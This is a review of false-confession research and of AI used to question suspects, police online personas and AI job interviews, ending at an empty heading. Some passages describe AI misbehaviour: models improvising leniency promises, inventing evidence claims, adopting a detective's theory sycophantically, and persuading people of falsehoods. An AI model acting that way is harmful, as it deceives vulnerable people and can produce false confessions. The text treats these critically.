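A voluntary false confession is one made without pressure from the police. In 2006 John Mark Karr volunteered a detailed false confession to the unsolved murder of JonBenét Ramsey, a six-year-old American girl. Some people confess falsely for notoriety, but the most common motive may be to protect someone else. In one study, 17 percent of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to the police, and about half of those said they did it to protect someone.

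In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to escape the interrogation or gain something. In 1989, after long interrogations, five teenagers confessed to taking part in the rape and assault of a jogger in New York's Central Park. Each played down his own part, blamed the others and expected to go home afterwards. They retracted their confessions immediately, but courts convicted them anyway. Years later Matias Reyes, a convicted rapist and murderer, said he had committed the crime alone, and DNA tests confirmed his guilt.

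In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe that he committed the crime. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother beaten to death. The police told him that he had failed an infallible polygraph test, and he began to doubt his own memory. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Eventually he described slashing her throat with a razor. He was convicted but soon released and exonerated. Such beliefs often fade, but two people whom DNA evidence cleared of a Nebraska murder after 20 years still had vivid memories of committing it.

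In *False Confessions* (2024), Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski treat confessions that protect someone else as a separate type. They also describe "leverage" confessions, in which a suspect hears that someone else has named him as a main culprit and admits to a smaller part to limit the damage. The Central Park confessions resemble these. Better questioning can prevent many compliant and internalised confessions but not voluntary ones, so investigators have to check any confession against other evidence, however fairly they obtained it.

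### The crashed computer and the shared answer

Psychologists have also produced false confessions in the laboratory, because it is hard to tell from a case history which tactic caused a confession. Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave students a fast or slow typing task and warned them not to press a certain key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing it. None of them had, and they all denied it at first. In some sessions, a woman posing as another participant said she had seen them press it. This false evidence raised the share of students who signed a confession from 48 to 94 percent. Students who typed fast and faced the false witness were also more likely to believe they were guilty and to invent details of how it happened than students who typed slowly and faced no witness.

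People can easily press a key by accident without noticing, so these students had reason to doubt themselves, whereas most real suspects know whether they committed the crime. Because every student was innocent, the experiment could not show how the same tactic affects guilty people.

Russano, Meissner and colleagues designed an experiment without these problems in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005). They paired each student with a woman secretly working for the researchers and told the pair to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In half of the sessions, the woman asked for help with a problem the student was supposed to solve alone, and most students broke the rule by giving her an answer. In the other sessions, she did not ask for help.

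An experimenter who didn't know whether the student had shared an answer then said that the student and the other participant had the same wrong answer. He accused the student of sharing it, warned that the professor might treat this as cheating and asked for a signed confession. He used minimisation with some students, offering sympathy and excuses such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was." He offered others a deal, saying they would only have to return for another session without extra credit if they signed, but would have to face the angry professor if they refused. The remaining students experienced both tactics or neither. Of the 296 students in the analysis, 71.6 percent of the guilty and 20.3 percent of the innocent signed.

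Innocent students reported feeling more pressure when the experimenter used minimisation (5.2 out of 10, compared with 3.5 without it). Guilty students did not, so a tactic that seems gentle to the person using it may put more pressure on innocent people than on guilty ones.

### What a confession is worth

A good tactic gets confessions from guilty people and not from innocent ones. Russano and colleagues measured this with a diagnosticity ratio, the percentage of guilty people who confess divided by the percentage of innocent people who do. Without either tactic, 46 percent of the guilty and 6 percent of the innocent confessed, a ratio of 7.67. With both, 87 percent of the guilty and 43 percent of the innocent confessed, a ratio of 2.02.

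Multiplying the odds of guilt before the confession by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If half of all suspects are guilty, the odds start at 1 to 1. A confession obtained without tactics raises them to 7.67 to 1, a probability of 7.67 / 8.67, or 88 percent. A confession obtained with both tactics raises them only to 2.02 to 1, a probability of 2.02 / 3.02, or 67 percent. If 80 percent of suspects are guilty, the odds start at 4 to 1, and the probability of guilt after a confession is 97 percent without tactics and 89 percent with both.

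| Tactics | True confessions | False confessions | Ratio | Chance of guilt after a confession, from 50% | Chance of guilt after a confession, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 88% | 97% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 84% | 95% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 82% | 95% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 67% | 89% |

At these rates, using both tactics on 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects would produce 41 more true confessions and 37 more false ones. Even if 80 percent of suspects were guilty, about one in nine confessions obtained with both tactics would be false, compared with about one in thirty with neither.

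Pressure makes a denial stronger evidence of innocence. If suspects are equally likely to be guilty or innocent before questioning, one who refuses to sign has a 36 percent chance of being guilty when the interrogator used neither tactic, and a 19 percent chance when the interrogator used both. Interrogators who have learned to reject denials will miss this evidence.

The ratios are imprecise because the groups were small. Each of the eight groups had about 37 students, so the 6 percent figure represents about two people. One more false confession in that group would have lowered the ratio of 7.67 to roughly 5.5. Russano and colleagues also found no significant interaction between the tactics and guilt, so they did not show that the tactics affect innocent people more strongly than guilty ones. The evidence is stronger that both tactics increased confessions, and there was no sign that innocence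 protected people from their effects.

### False memories of committing a crime

Peter Reilly's case suggests that questioning can make someone remember a crime he did not commit. *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (Shaw and Porter, 2015) tested this on 60 Canadian students with the method of the lost-in-the-mall studies. Shaw told 30 of them that between the ages of 11 and 14 they had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon, and that the police had become involved. According to their parents or other caregivers, none of this had happened. She told the other 30 about an invented event that was not a crime, such as a dog attack.

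Shaw interviewed each student three times, about a week apart, and added true details, such as a friend's name, to the invented event. No student remembered the event at first. She told them that most people can retrieve lost memories if they try hard enough, guided them through imagining the scene and asked them to practise every night at home. If they asked whether a detail was right, she might give confirmatory feedback by saying it sounded like what their parents had described.

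Shaw and Porter judged that by the third interview, 21 of the 30 students told they had committed a crime, or 70 percent, had a false memory of doing so. To qualify, a student had to give at least ten details, including some Shaw had not supplied, and, after learning that the event was invented, say that they had believed it happened.

Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, objected that Shaw and Porter's criteria did not separate memory from belief. They asked trained judges to reclassify the same reports. Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, the judges also found false memories in 70 percent of students. Using two other sets of criteria that do separate memory from belief, they found false memories in 30 and 26 percent, and in both cases another 43 percent seemed to believe in or imagine the crime without remembering it. In two further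 experiments, members of the public read some of the reports that Shaw and Porter had counted as memories. They were much less confident that the student was remembering when Wade's judges had classified the report as a belief.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that other researchers found calculation errors in Shaw and Porter's paper, but the errors did not alter the main findings.

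The lower figures are better estimates of false memory, and they are close to the 30.4 percent that Scoboria and colleagues found across eight earlier studies. But a suspect who believes he is guilty without remembering the crime may also confess, so the other 43 percent matter too. The experiment doesn't show how many students would have confessed, because nobody asked them to sign anything or accept a punishment. It also used two weeks of guided imagination, which few police interrogations involve.

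### Details that only the culprit should know

Real cases show that people also confess falsely when the stakes are high. Drizin and Leo collected 125 proven false confessions in the United States between 1971 and 2002. A confession counted as proven false if, for example, the supposed murder victim turned up alive, the suspect could not have been at the scene, someone else was shown to be guilty, or a DNA test cleared the suspect. In the cases where the length of the interrogation was known, just over a third of the total, the average was 16.3 hours, including any breaks. North American investigators estimate that a typical interrogation lasts 1.6 hours. Long interrogations may be more common in serious cases, which are also the ones lawyers reinvestigate, so the comparison does not prove that length alone caused the confessions.

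Many false confessions are convincing because they contain details that an innocent person should not know. Garrett examined the first 38 false confessions in the Innocence Project's DNA exoneration files and found that 36 contained facts about the crime that were not public. When he expanded the set to 66 confessions, 62 (94 percent) contained such facts.

Some of these people had heard the details from witnesses or local gossip, and others got them from the police. An officer may feed facts to a suspect deliberately, but he can also do it without noticing when he asks leading questions, shows the suspect photographs of the scene or takes him there. Presuming guilt makes this more likely, because an officer who is sure the suspect was present sees no harm in mentioning details he thinks the suspect already knows. After they have gone over the account several times, both may forget who mentioned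 a detail first.

In 1963 two young women were murdered in New York. Several months later, detectives interrogated 19-year-old George Whitmore for 26 hours without recording it and produced a 61-page confession with accurate details of the crime scene. But on the day of the murders, Whitmore had been in New Jersey, watching Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech on television.

Reid and Associates tell investigators to hold back facts that are not public, so that they can test whether a suspect knows them. The test works only if the officers follow this advice, and a court needs a recording of the entire interrogation to know whether they did. A recording of the confession alone would show the suspect giving accurate details, but not where he learned them.

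A confession can also weaken evidence that contradicts it. In a 2016 experiment, participants were with a woman when someone stole money from a nearby office. Ninety-five percent continued to support her alibi when they heard that she denied the theft, but only 45 percent did when they heard that she had admitted it.

### PEACE and the comparison with accusatory methods

Police in England and Wales changed how they question suspects after a series of wrongful convictions. In 1972 the police manipulated three boys into confessing to arson, and two of them also confessed to murdering Maxwell Confait. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions three years later. The case led to a law, in force since 1986, that requires officers to record interviews with suspects and gives vulnerable suspects the support of an "appropriate adult".

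Officers continued to aim for confessions, however. After further wrongful convictions over terrorist bombings, police officers, psychologists and lawyers developed a new model called PEACE, introduced in 1992. The letters stand for its five parts:

1. Preparation and planning: the interviewer decides what the interview needs to cover.
2. Engage and explain: the interviewer builds rapport and explains the ground rules.
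3. Account: the suspect gives a full account, and the interviewer explores it.
4. Closure: the interviewer brings the interview to an orderly end.
5. Evaluate: the interviewer assesses the information and how the interview went.

PEACE is an information-gathering interview that seeks a full and accurate account and doesn't presume guilt. A confession is a valuable outcome of such an interview but not its main goal (Schell-Leugers, 2026). Under the principles behind PEACE, officers may still question a suspect persistently, and they should compare what the suspect says with what they already know or can establish.

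An interviewer can challenge a suspect without accusing him by choosing when to reveal evidence. Suppose CCTV shows a man near the pub on the night of the fight. An accusatory interrogator might start with the footage, whereas an information-gathering interviewer would first ask the man where he had been. If he is guilty and unaware of the camera, he may say he stayed at home, but an innocent passer-by has little reason to lie. In a meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite, revealing evidence late made guilty people contradict it more often, by 0.70 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on innocent people.

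In 2012 Meissner and others combined earlier studies of both approaches. In police interviews, either approach produced more confessions than direct questioning, which only asks the suspect whether he did it. The researchers did not know which suspects were guilty, so they could not tell how many of those confessions were true. In laboratory experiments, both approaches increased true confessions, but the accusatory approach also increased false ones. The researchers urged caution because there were few studies.

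*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) updated the review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy, and combined 29 experiments, again mostly with students. The table gives the odds ratios with 95 percent confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 means that the first method in the row produced more confessions, and an interval that includes 1 means that the difference could be due to chance.

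| Comparison | True confessions | False confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Accusatory vs information-gathering | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.05) | 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97) |
| Accusatory vs direct questioning | 1.33 (0.85 to 2.10) | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02) |
| Information-gathering vs direct questioning | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59) | 0.69 (0.27 to 1.78) |

An odds ratio of 4.41 means that if 10 percent of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, about 33 percent would confess in an accusatory one, which is about 3.3 times as many rather than 4.41 times. The interval around the odds ratio puts that 33 percent between 16 and 55 percent.

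Catlin and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that information-gathering produces more true confessions than accusatory methods. Their data lean that way, but the difference is not statistically significant and they rate their certainty as low. A more cautious conclusion is that police who give up accusatory methods have no clear reason to expect fewer true confessions. The evidence that they would get fewer false confessions is stronger, and Catlin and colleagues rate it as moderate. They also found signs that studies with weaker results may have gone unpublished, mainly those comparing accusatory methods with direct questioning, which could have inflated the ratio of 3.03.

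Kassin and colleagues recommend replacing accusatory methods with information-gathering ones. They also want police to have evidence against a suspect before interrogating him, to record the whole process, and to stop presenting false evidence and offering excuses that imply leniency. Some of the interrogation industry has moved in this direction. In 2017 Wicklander-Zulawski, a large American training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique, partly because of the risk of false confessions.

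### The defence of accusatory interrogation

The Reid manual says that its techniques persuade guilty people to confess but do not compel innocent people to do so. Russano and colleagues point out that it offers no data for this. The manual also denies that minimisation promises leniency, and says that suspects who hear a promise are engaging in "wishful thinking". Wishful thinking doesn't explain why people who read a transcript in experiments also inferred leniency, since they had nothing to gain from it.

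The criticism of the laboratory studies is stronger. In a review, Welner and colleagues argue that students in staged exercises do not face the pressures of a serious criminal investigation. A student who signs a confession to sharing an answer risks an awkward conversation with a professor, whereas a murder suspect risks decades in prison. John E. Reid and Associates hosts the review on its website but did not write it.

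Russano and colleagues accept that real confession rates may be lower for this reason, but they expect the psychology to be the same. Real interrogations can also involve pressures that no ethics committee would allow in a laboratory, such as a night without sleep or the threat of a long sentence. The experiments can therefore show that a tactic increases false confessions under controlled conditions, but not what percentage of innocent suspects confess to the police. In proven cases, people have confessed falsely to murder after similar tactics.

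In the cheating study, the researchers excluded 18 students who refused to help with the answer, so the guilty group may have contained more compliant people than the innocent group. This could exaggerate the difference between true and false confession rates, but Russano and colleagues report that including those students did not change the pattern. According to Catlin and colleagues, a later analysis of studies of this type found that keeping everyone in their assigned group reduced the effect of innocence but did not remove it.

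Estimates of how often false confessions occur are even less certain. Welner and colleagues cite Cassell's calculation that false confessions cause about one in 30,000 convictions, which they give as 0.006 percent, although one in 30,000 is 0.003 percent. They also cite the US National Registry of Exonerations, where 13 percent of cases involve a false confession. The two figures are not comparable because the registry covers only convictions already known to be wrong. Leo and Ofshe replied to Cassell that no one could calculate a rate, because police did not record their interrogations or keep the necessary statistics, and most false confessions went unreported. More American states now require recording, but a recording does not establish whether the suspect is guilty.

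## Using software to question suspects

No public record shows a police force letting software on its own question a suspect in custody. The nearest precedent dates from the early 1980s, when the CIA had a simple program called Analiza repeatedly interrogate one of its own agents, identified as Joe Hardesty, according to VICE's *The CIA Used Artificial Intelligence to Interrogate Its Own Agents*.

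Chinese police have since come closest to using software to question suspects, though an officer still asks the questions. In *Research and Exploration of an Intelligent Interrogation Transcription System for Public Security*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2025) name two systems already in use, one of them in Liuzhou, that analyse a suspect's answers, recommend follow-up questions and draft the record. The researchers, from Nanjing Police University, designed a similar system that looks for gaps in the suspect's story and might prompt the officer to ask where the suspect was at a certain time. They report that it cuts the time spent on the record by more than half, but they describe no experiment to support that figure. The system can also expand an officer's shorthand note about the suspect's rights into the full official notification, so a court could read a complete warning even if nobody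 gave one.

Other Chinese products assess the suspect rather than the suspect's answers. The Star's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (2026) describes a camera system from Lianxin Technology that more than 30 police stations have used. The system produces a personality assessment, including the person's risk of committing a crime, after the suspect looks at the camera for about ten seconds. A system from another company, Tiandy, monitors detainees' vital signs and can warn when an officer breaks the rules by interrogating someone alone.

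Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom* lists police uses of AI such as reviewing evidence and managing cases, but not questioning suspects. British forces are unlikely to start using AI for this soon. In August 2026, forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal cases, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026).

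### Police personas online

Outside custody, some American police already have software that talks to suspects without telling them it is software. The New York company Massive Blue sells a product called Overwatch, which scans social media for possible suspects and contacts them as an invented person. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes personas including Jason, a shy, bilingual 14-year-old; a 25-year-old woman from Michigan whose parents came from Yemen; and escorts, pimps and protesters. Police can have up to 50 personas, according to The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*.

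Overwatch has no significant known results. The sheriff's office in Pinal County, Arizona, had made no arrests with it after six months, though it was following a lead in an arson case. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online* puts the county's contract at $360,000, while Criminal Legal News puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars. When a county supervisor asked how the program worked, the chief deputy declined to give details, citing "trade secrets". The county also rejected a public records request that the journalist Jason Koebler filed and published as *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*. Most of what is known about the program comes from documents that Koebler's news site, 404 Media, obtained from police departments.

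Lying about who you are is not entrapment under American law, though critics on the left and right have called the personas entrapment. In *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*, an article about detectives who use AI-altered photographs, an expert explains that police entrap someone only if they draw him into a crime he was not already disposed to commit. But persistence can matter. In Jacobson v. United States (1992), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal pornography after government agents had spent 26 months sending him mail under false names. A persona can keep writing to thousands of people with almost none of the effort those agents needed.

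The "college protester" persona raises a different problem, because protest is lawful and people may stop speaking freely if any new contact could be the police. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) shows that people were still raising this objection in August 2026. Criminal Legal News also asks whether the message logs are protected against tampering and whether detectives could leave messages out. A defence lawyer needs every message to find out whether the suspect or the software first mentioned a crime.

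### Whether software would remove the causes of false confession

No researcher appears to have had an AI interrogator accuse both guilty and innocent people and counted how many in each group confessed. Predictions about AI interrogators therefore rest mostly on experiments with human interrogators.

Software could start from a presumption of guilt because detectives write its brief, even though it has no career to advance or hunch to defend. A system told to question "the offender" about the pub fight starts with the same presumption as an accusatory interrogator. A risk score from a camera could have the same effect, and so could sycophancy if the model adopts the detective's theory of the case. All of this is inference, though human interrogators who expected guilt did ask more incriminating questions.

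Another danger is that, because software makes questioning cheap, police could use it on people they have little reason to suspect. If software questioned 1,000 people, 100 of them guilty, and got confessions at the rates Russano and colleagues found without pressure tactics (46 percent of the guilty and 6 percent of the innocent), it would obtain 46 true confessions and 54 false ones. Even a small error rate produces many false confessions when most of the people questioned are innocent.

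Software does not cut corners because it is tired, as a detective may, but it can also keep questioning a suspect long after a detective would have to stop, until the suspect gives in. An operator could program it to stop on time, for example by following the rules in England and Wales, which normally entitle a detainee to eight hours' continuous rest in any 24. Whether software makes a suspect's exhaustion more or less dangerous depends on how the operator sets those limits. The evidence that sleeplessness increases false confessions does not come from AI interviews.

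A generative interviewer, unlike a scripted one, can improvise threats and promises. The risk is greatest with promises, because developers train models to be helpful and reassuring. "Explaining what happened can only help you" sounds kind, but it is untrue for many suspects and hints at leniency. Study participants who only read an interrogation transcript inferred leniency from sympathetic remarks, so the effect doesn't need a human voice or face. Since models do not always follow instructions, an operator who bans promises would also have to check that the ban works.

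The strongest data on AI interviewers concern claims about evidence. Chan and colleagues told a chatbot to cite police records, which made witnesses more likely to accept false details. These witnesses were describing a stranger's robbery and had nothing to lose by agreeing, so the result does not carry over directly to suspects. A model can also make false claims without being instructed to. Milne and May are preparing a classification of language-model errors in police work that includes false statements and misrepresentations of the material the model received. In an interrogation, either error could produce a false claim that the police have certain evidence. Peter Reilly began to doubt his memory after hearing that a supposedly infallible machine had caught him lying, and some suspects may trust a computer in a similar way.

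Software could help most by preventing leaks of case details to suspects. It cannot reveal a fact that its operator never gave it, and it can save every word, so a court could see who first mentioned a detail. The Nanjing design loses the first advantage because it connects the model to evidence and case records. A model could also misattribute a detail, telling the suspect "you said there was a bottle" when the model had mentioned the bottle first. Human interrogators make this mistake too. The Intercept (2026) describes police who let slip nonpublic details and later told the suspect that he had supplied them.

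### Noriega's case for an AI interrogator

Maria Noriega proposed in the journal *Futures* in 2020 that an AI interrogator could reduce racial and gender bias and make suspects more cooperative. She argued that this could lead to fewer false confessions.

Noriega's argument assumes that software would not have the prejudices of the officers it replaces, but language models can pick up prejudices from the human writing they learn from. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements from hypothetical defendants and asked for a verdict. With no other information about the defendants, the models convicted 68.7 percent of those who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard American English. Newer models may do better. An operator can also test a model on thousands of matched statements,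 which is impossible with a detective, so Noriega's claim is more convincing as a hypothesis for a police force to check than as an assumption.

Her second assumption is that suspects would cooperate more. People sometimes disclose more when they think no one is listening, but a suspect has good reason to care who will read his answers. And more cooperation would help only if it produced more accurate information. Innocent people waive their rights more often than guilty ones, and a friendly machine could encourage more of them to talk without a lawyer.

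### Persuasive models and reluctant suspects

Language models can change people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either a person or the model. When the model had some personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 percent higher than after a debate with a human. Without that information, the model's advantage was not statistically significant.

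The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), included nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. However, a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations).

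These effects probably overstate what a model could do to a suspect by argument alone. Participants risked nothing by agreeing a little more with a policy, whereas a suspect who confesses may spend years in prison. A suspect also usually knows whether he committed the crime, while few people know first-hand whether a conspiracy theory is true. However, the participants were at home and could close the browser window, and nobody had locked them up or told them that talking would get them released.

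An experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) is more relevant to interrogation because its participants could earn money for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose particular answers to quiz questions. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when the model argued for correct answers and fell by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The model was about as good at persuading people of falsehoods as of truths. An interrogator with that ability would be dangerous, because the value of a confession depends on innocent people being much harder to persuade to confess than guilty ones.

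### Evidence that never existed

Police in many American states can lie to an adult suspect about evidence, and software can now fabricate evidence to support the lie. Two experiments from before generative AI suggest that fabricated evidence has a stronger effect than the lie alone. In *Innocent but proven guilty* (2009), Nash and Wade had students play a computerised gambling game and then falsely accused them of taking money from the bank. Some students watched a doctored video of themselves doing it, while others were only told that a video existed. Those who saw the video were more likely to confess without resistance and to believe they had done it.

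A false video can also produce false accusations. Wade, Green and Nash (2010) falsely told 60 students that the person playing beside them had cheated, and asked them to sign a witness statement only if they had seen it happen. Nearly 40 percent of those who watched a doctored video signed at the first request, compared with 10 percent of those who were only told about a video and about 5 percent of those who heard nothing about one. As with the crashed computer, students in the 2009 experiment could have taken the money by accident, so a video would be less likely to convince a man who knows he was in another city.

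Nash and Wade had to film and edit a video for each student. A generative system could make a photograph, a laboratory report or a friend's recorded confession in seconds, and adjust it after each denial. No experiment has measured how many innocent suspects would confess if questioned this way. Fakes may also damage honest interviewing. Once suspects know that police can fake footage, they have reason to dismiss genuine CCTV if they are guilty, or to doubt that the truth will clear them if they are innocent.

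### The law on deception

American courts consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a confession was voluntary, and a lie by the police does not by itself make it involuntary. In Frazier v. Cupp (1969), officers falsely told Frazier, a murder suspect, that his cousin had confessed. The Supreme Court ruled his confession admissible, noting that the questioning was short and that he was an adult of normal intelligence.

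State courts disagree about whether to admit confessions that police obtained with fabricated evidence. In Florida v. Cayward (1989), police showed a 19-year-old two fake laboratory reports that tied him to the murder of his niece. A Florida appeals court excluded his confession, partly because a false document could later end up in a court file and be mistaken for a real one. In State v. Patton (2003), a New Jersey court also excluded a confession, which police had obtained with a fake tape of an officer posing as an eyewitness. But in Sheriff v. Bessey (1996), Nevada's supreme court accepted a confession that followed a false laboratory report.

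Cayward allows police to lie verbally but not to fabricate evidence. A cloned voice would count as fabrication, since it turns the spoken lie in Frazier into a recording. A chatbot that types "the laboratory found your DNA on the bottle" is harder to classify. The sentence is a verbal claim, but it looks like a record, and the suspect may take it for an extract from one.

Children have more protection. Illinois and Oregon passed laws in 2021 that presume a minor's confession inadmissible or involuntary if police used deception to get it, and several other states have followed. The prosecution can still try to show that the confession was voluntary.

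The rule in England and Wales is stricter. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court must exclude a confession, even a true one, unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the police did not obtain it by oppression or through anything likely to make it unreliable. The court can also exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair. In R v Mason (1988), police falsely told an arson suspect and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint on a piece of the petrol bomb, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. The Blavatnik School notes that no statute expressly regulates AI in British criminal proceedings, so a court would apply the 1984 Act to an AI interviewer.

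Suspects who don't know they are talking to the police have fewer protections in the United States. In Illinois v. Perkins (1990), an undercover officer in a jail asked a prisoner whether he had ever killed anyone. The Supreme Court held that the officer did not have to warn the prisoner of his rights, because someone who thinks he is talking to a fellow prisoner does not feel the pressure of police custody. The same reasoning could probably apply to an AI persona. But once the state has formally charged someone, Massiah v. United States (1964) bars its agents from deliberately drawing out statements about that charge without the person's lawyer. A persona that asked about the charge would break this rule, so Massive Blue's customers would need to check for charges before each conversation. English courts are less permissive. In R v Christou (1992), the Court of Appeal said that police must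 not use an undercover pose to get around the official code when questioning a suspect.

### Who made the promise

Suppose an AI interviewer tells the pub suspect, "If it was self-defence, you'll be home tonight." No officer chose those words or knew about them. The suspect admits throwing a punch in self-defence, and the police charge him and keep him in custody.

In England and Wales, it should matter little whether an officer or a program questioned the suspect, because the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 covers "anything said or done" that was likely to make the confession unreliable. American constitutional law treats a confession as involuntary only if the state coerced it. The Supreme Court found such coercion in Arizona v. Fulminante (1991), where a paid informant in prison had offered to protect a man from other inmates if he told the truth about a killing. If an informant's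 offer counts as the state's, an offer made by a program that police installed and switched on should count too. The Illinois law on minors is harder to apply to software. It defines deception as an officer's *knowing* communication of false facts about evidence or unauthorised statements about leniency, so if a model invented a fingerprint, a prosecutor could argue that no officer had knowingly communicated a false fact.

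Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, addresses the wider problem that police increasingly rely on systems with no agency of their own. In a 2024 civil case, Air Canada told a British Columbia tribunal that it was not responsible for its website chatbot's false statement about refunds. The tribunal held the airline liable for everything on its website. Courts should likewise treat any promise made by a police force's software as the force's own. Otherwise a force could benefit from promises that its officers are not allowed to make, as long as nobody read the transcript until afterwards.

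### Whether any use is defensible

Using software to question a suspect is most defensible when the offence is minor and the suspect is at home, has had legal advice and can choose a human interviewer instead. He would know he was talking to software and that police would read his answers. The system would follow a script. It would give the official warning, ask for his account and ask neutral follow-up questions, without mentioning evidence, commenting on his honesty or predicting what would happen to him. He could stop at any time, and his lawyer would get the full log. If he admitted the offence, an officer would check the admission against facts the system was never given. Children and vulnerable adults would always have a human interviewer.

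Each condition removes something police might have wanted from a generative interrogator, and what remains is close to a questionnaire. In *Risks of AI-Embedded Investigative Interrogations and Regulatory Frameworks*, Zhan and Qiu think rejecting AI in interrogations altogether is impractical and want the law to keep it in a supporting role. Software can support an interrogation without asking questions, for instance by recording it, timing the breaks and alerting a supervisor when an officer makes the suspect a promise.

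The case against using generative interviewers is stronger for suspects in custody than for witnesses. A chatbot may interview forty witnesses weeks before an officer could, while they remember more. A suspect in custody is already at the police station, so using a chatbot saves the officer's time but doesn't help capture a memory before it fades. The suspect cannot easily leave, and an innocent one who confesses may spend years in prison before anyone finds the mistake. Police should not use such a system on suspects in custody until someone has tested it on guilty and innocent people and shown that it does not increase false confessions.

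## Interviewing job applicants

Employers already use generative AI to interview applicants without a human interviewer present, and researchers have tested one such system in a randomised trial covering tens of thousands of applications. No comparable trial exists for software that questions witnesses or suspects. The hiring trial mostly shows who got hired, and provides little evidence about whether applicants' answers were true.

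The witness to the pub fight usually gains nothing by saying a coat was dark, so the main danger is that an interviewer changes her memory. A job applicant is describing himself and has something to gain. When asked about his last job, he can describe the spreadsheet he built or the angry customers he calmed down, and both may be true. If he thinks the employer prefers spreadsheets, he will talk about the spreadsheet and may exaggerate how much of it he built. The employer then gets a different picture of him even though his memory hasn't changed. There is no film of his last job either, so the employer has little to check his account against until he starts work.

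### From the invitation to the decision

An applicant for a call centre job learns from the interview invitation who or what will assess her. She prepares for that audience, so the invitation can change her answers before the interview begins.

A job applicant may record her answers on a website with no interviewer present. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that these "asynchronous" interviews are replacing face-to-face ones. If she misunderstands a question, she has nobody to ask. A generative interviewer instead holds a conversation, converting her speech to text and reading its replies aloud in a synthetic voice. If it asks a leading question, such as "You're comfortable working nights, aren't you?", it reveals the answer the employer wants.

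An AI interviewer's follow-up questions and praise can change an applicant's account. If she says that calls got shorter after she rewrote a script, and the system asks by what percentage, she may invent a number because admitting that nobody measured it sounds weak. If the system praises a story about sales but not one about helping a colleague, she will probably tell more stories about sales.

The record of an interview can misrepresent what an applicant said. The transcript may contain speech-recognition errors, and a summary may turn "I helped train new staff" into "trained new staff". Her score may depend on how she talks. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that an AI interviewer that converses fluently can still ask irrelevant questions or favour a communication style unrelated to the job. A recruiter who bases a decision on the score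 and summary may never hear her answers, and so may miss these errors.

### A field experiment in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, the experiment randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

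Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, such as shift work, career goals and previous jobs, and both could tailor their follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

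In a survey of the company's recruiters, 61 percent expected the AI's interviews to be worse, and only 15 percent expected them to lead to more offers.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

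For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviewer led to about ten more job offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still in the job after a month. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The retention result is easy to misread because it counts everyone who applied. Among people who started work, the published counts give a one-month retention rate of 82 percent in both groups (626 of 763 after a human interview and 2,172 of 2,653 after an AI one). A larger share of applicants in the AI group were in work after a month because more of them got offers and started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6 percent retention advantage among people who accepted an offer and started, but in the original paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

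### What the transcripts showed

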